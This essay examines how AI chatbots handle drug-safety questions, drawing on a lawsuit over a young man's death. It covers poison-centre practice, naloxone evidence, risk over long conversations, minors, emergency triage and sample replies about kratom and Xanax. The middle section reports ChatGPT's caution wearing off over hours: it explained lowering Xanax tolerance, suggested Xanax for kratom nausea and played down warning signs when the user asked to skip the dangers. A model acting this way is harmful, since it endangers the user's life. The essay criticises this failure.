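Poison-centre specialists, who can't see their callers, ask what the person took, when, with what else and how they feel now, and often call back later to check. A chatbot can ask the same questions, but Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that AI doesn't ask the follow-up questions it needs to. He also said it can't pick up on verbal cues or body language, which is true of any text chat. A chatbot can't hear slurred speech in a text message, and unlike the volunteers on overdose hotlines, it usually can't call an ambulance when someone stops replying. It should therefore send people to a human much sooner than a specialist on the phone would need to.

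Some people also worry that safety advice encourages drug use. Studies have generally found that needle exchanges don't increase it, but most of the exchanges' clients were injecting already. The evidence on naloxone is more mixed. Rees and colleagues (2019) estimated that laws widening access to it cut opioid deaths by around a tenth, while Doleac and Mukherjee (2022) found no reduction in deaths and more opioid-related emergency visits. They attribute this to some people taking more risks when an antidote is at hand.

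This objection is strongest for a curious user who has never taken kratom. The assistant can reduce the problem by explaining the risks to that person without explaining how to get high. Telling someone that taking kratom with Xanax can stop their breathing is unlikely to tempt them to try it.

### When caution wears off in a long conversation

Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to ask for help with a possible Xanax overdose. ChatGPT's first answer was excellent, saying that Nelson was in "a life-threatening medical emergency" and urging him to get help. Over the next ten hours, as more questions came from the account, ChatGPT explained how to lower his tolerance to Xanax and told him that Xanax could ease nausea from kratom. He then seems to have taken both. He asked whether the mixture could blur his vision, adding that he didn't want to hear about the dangers. ChatGPT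 mentioned that the drugs might be depressing his nervous system, but said the blurring was probably temporary. Smolin said he would have told Nelson that he couldn't answer without discussing the dangers.

OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. The complaint also blames GPT-4o's context window, the limited stretch of recent text that the model can take into account. It alleges that old warnings dropped out of the window while the memory feature kept details about Nelson's drug use and preferences.

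Even a low rate of bad answers adds up. The complaint says Nelson was sending about 1,400 messages a month towards the end. Suppose a tenth of them were about drugs and each answer had a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. The chance of at least one dangerous answer in a month would be

1 − 0.99^140 ≈ 0.76

At a risk of 0.1 per cent per answer, the cumulative risk would still be 13 per cent. Developers who test only single answers will therefore underestimate the danger to their heaviest users.

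An assistant should keep a list of what the person has taken and when, and check each new question against it. It can change a warning when it learns new facts, but not because the person is irritated or describes the same dose in milder terms. After an emergency, the assistant shouldn't return to ordinary drug questions until the person has spoken to a doctor or a poison centre.

### Minors

Nelson was 18 when he asked his first question about kratom, so rules for minors wouldn't have protected him. Such rules still matter, because many teenagers use chatbots. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, including extra care with dangerous activities and substances. The company has also begun estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT.

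If an assistant has good reason to think a user is under 18, it should not help them plan drug use. It should explain the dangers plainly and encourage them to talk to an adult they trust. But it should give minors the same warning about mixing drugs and the same emergency advice as anyone else, and it should never ask for someone's age before telling them to call an ambulance.

Alerting parents is more difficult. A parent who knows may save a child's life, but teenagers who expect an alert may stop asking. Reddy and colleagues (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin. If the clinics had to tell parents about prescribed contraceptives, 59 per cent said they would stop using some or all of the services or delay tests and treatment. These were stated intentions about a different subject, but they suggest that routine alerts would stop many teenagers from asking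 about drugs. Alerts seem easier to justify when a child's life is in immediate danger.

### When to send someone for emergency care

The family's complaint cites a test in which ChatGPT Health missed more than half of high-risk emergencies, including cases of respiratory failure. An assistant needs simple rules for drug emergencies, and the rules should err towards calling for help.

| What the user describes | What the assistant should say |
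| --- | --- |
| Someone can't be woken, is breathing slowly or with long gaps, is gurgling, has blue or grey lips, or is having a seizure | Call an ambulance now. Give naloxone if you have it, follow the operator's instructions and stay with them |
| Someone is awake but very drowsy, confused or struggling to breathe | Call an ambulance now, and don't let them "sleep it off" |
| Someone has mixed drugs or taken more than they meant to, but is alert and breathing normally | Call a poison centre now, without waiting for symptoms, and don't stay alone |

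Naloxone doesn't reverse Xanax or alcohol, but it's still worth giving because it can reverse the effects of any opioids in the mixture and does little harm if there are none. It can wear off before the drugs do, so the person needs an ambulance even if they wake up. If the user seems hesitant to call for fear of arrest, the assistant should mention that most US states give callers at least some protection from drug-possession charges.

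### An answer about kratom and Xanax

Suppose an American user writes that they have taken a lot of kratom, feel sick and want to know whether Xanax would help. The assistant could reply:

> No, please don't take Xanax, and don't drink alcohol or take any other sedative. Combined with kratom, they can slow your breathing until it stops, even in your sleep. Call Poison Control now at 1-800-222-1222. It's free and confidential, and they can help with the nausea too. Call 911 instead if you feel very drowsy or confused, or if it's getting hard to breathe. Have you had any alcohol, Xanax, opioids or 7-OH today? Is anyone with you? If so, ask them to stay, and to call 911 if they can't wake you or your breathing sounds slow or strange. I'm an AI, so I can't check on you or call for help myself. If you normally take Xanax every day, tell Poison Control, because stopping it suddenly can also be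 dangerous.

The reply doesn't mention that health authorities disagree about kratom, because that wouldn't change what this person should do. The last paragraph matters because people who depend on benzodiazepines can have seizures if they stop abruptly.

The user may reply that they have combined the two before and just want to know how much to take. The assistant should keep to its first answer:

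> I won't suggest an amount, because nobody knows one that's safe after a lot of kratom. You were fine last time, but tonight could be different because kratom varies in strength and you may have taken more. I urge you to call Poison Control before you take anything else. Have you had anything to drink?
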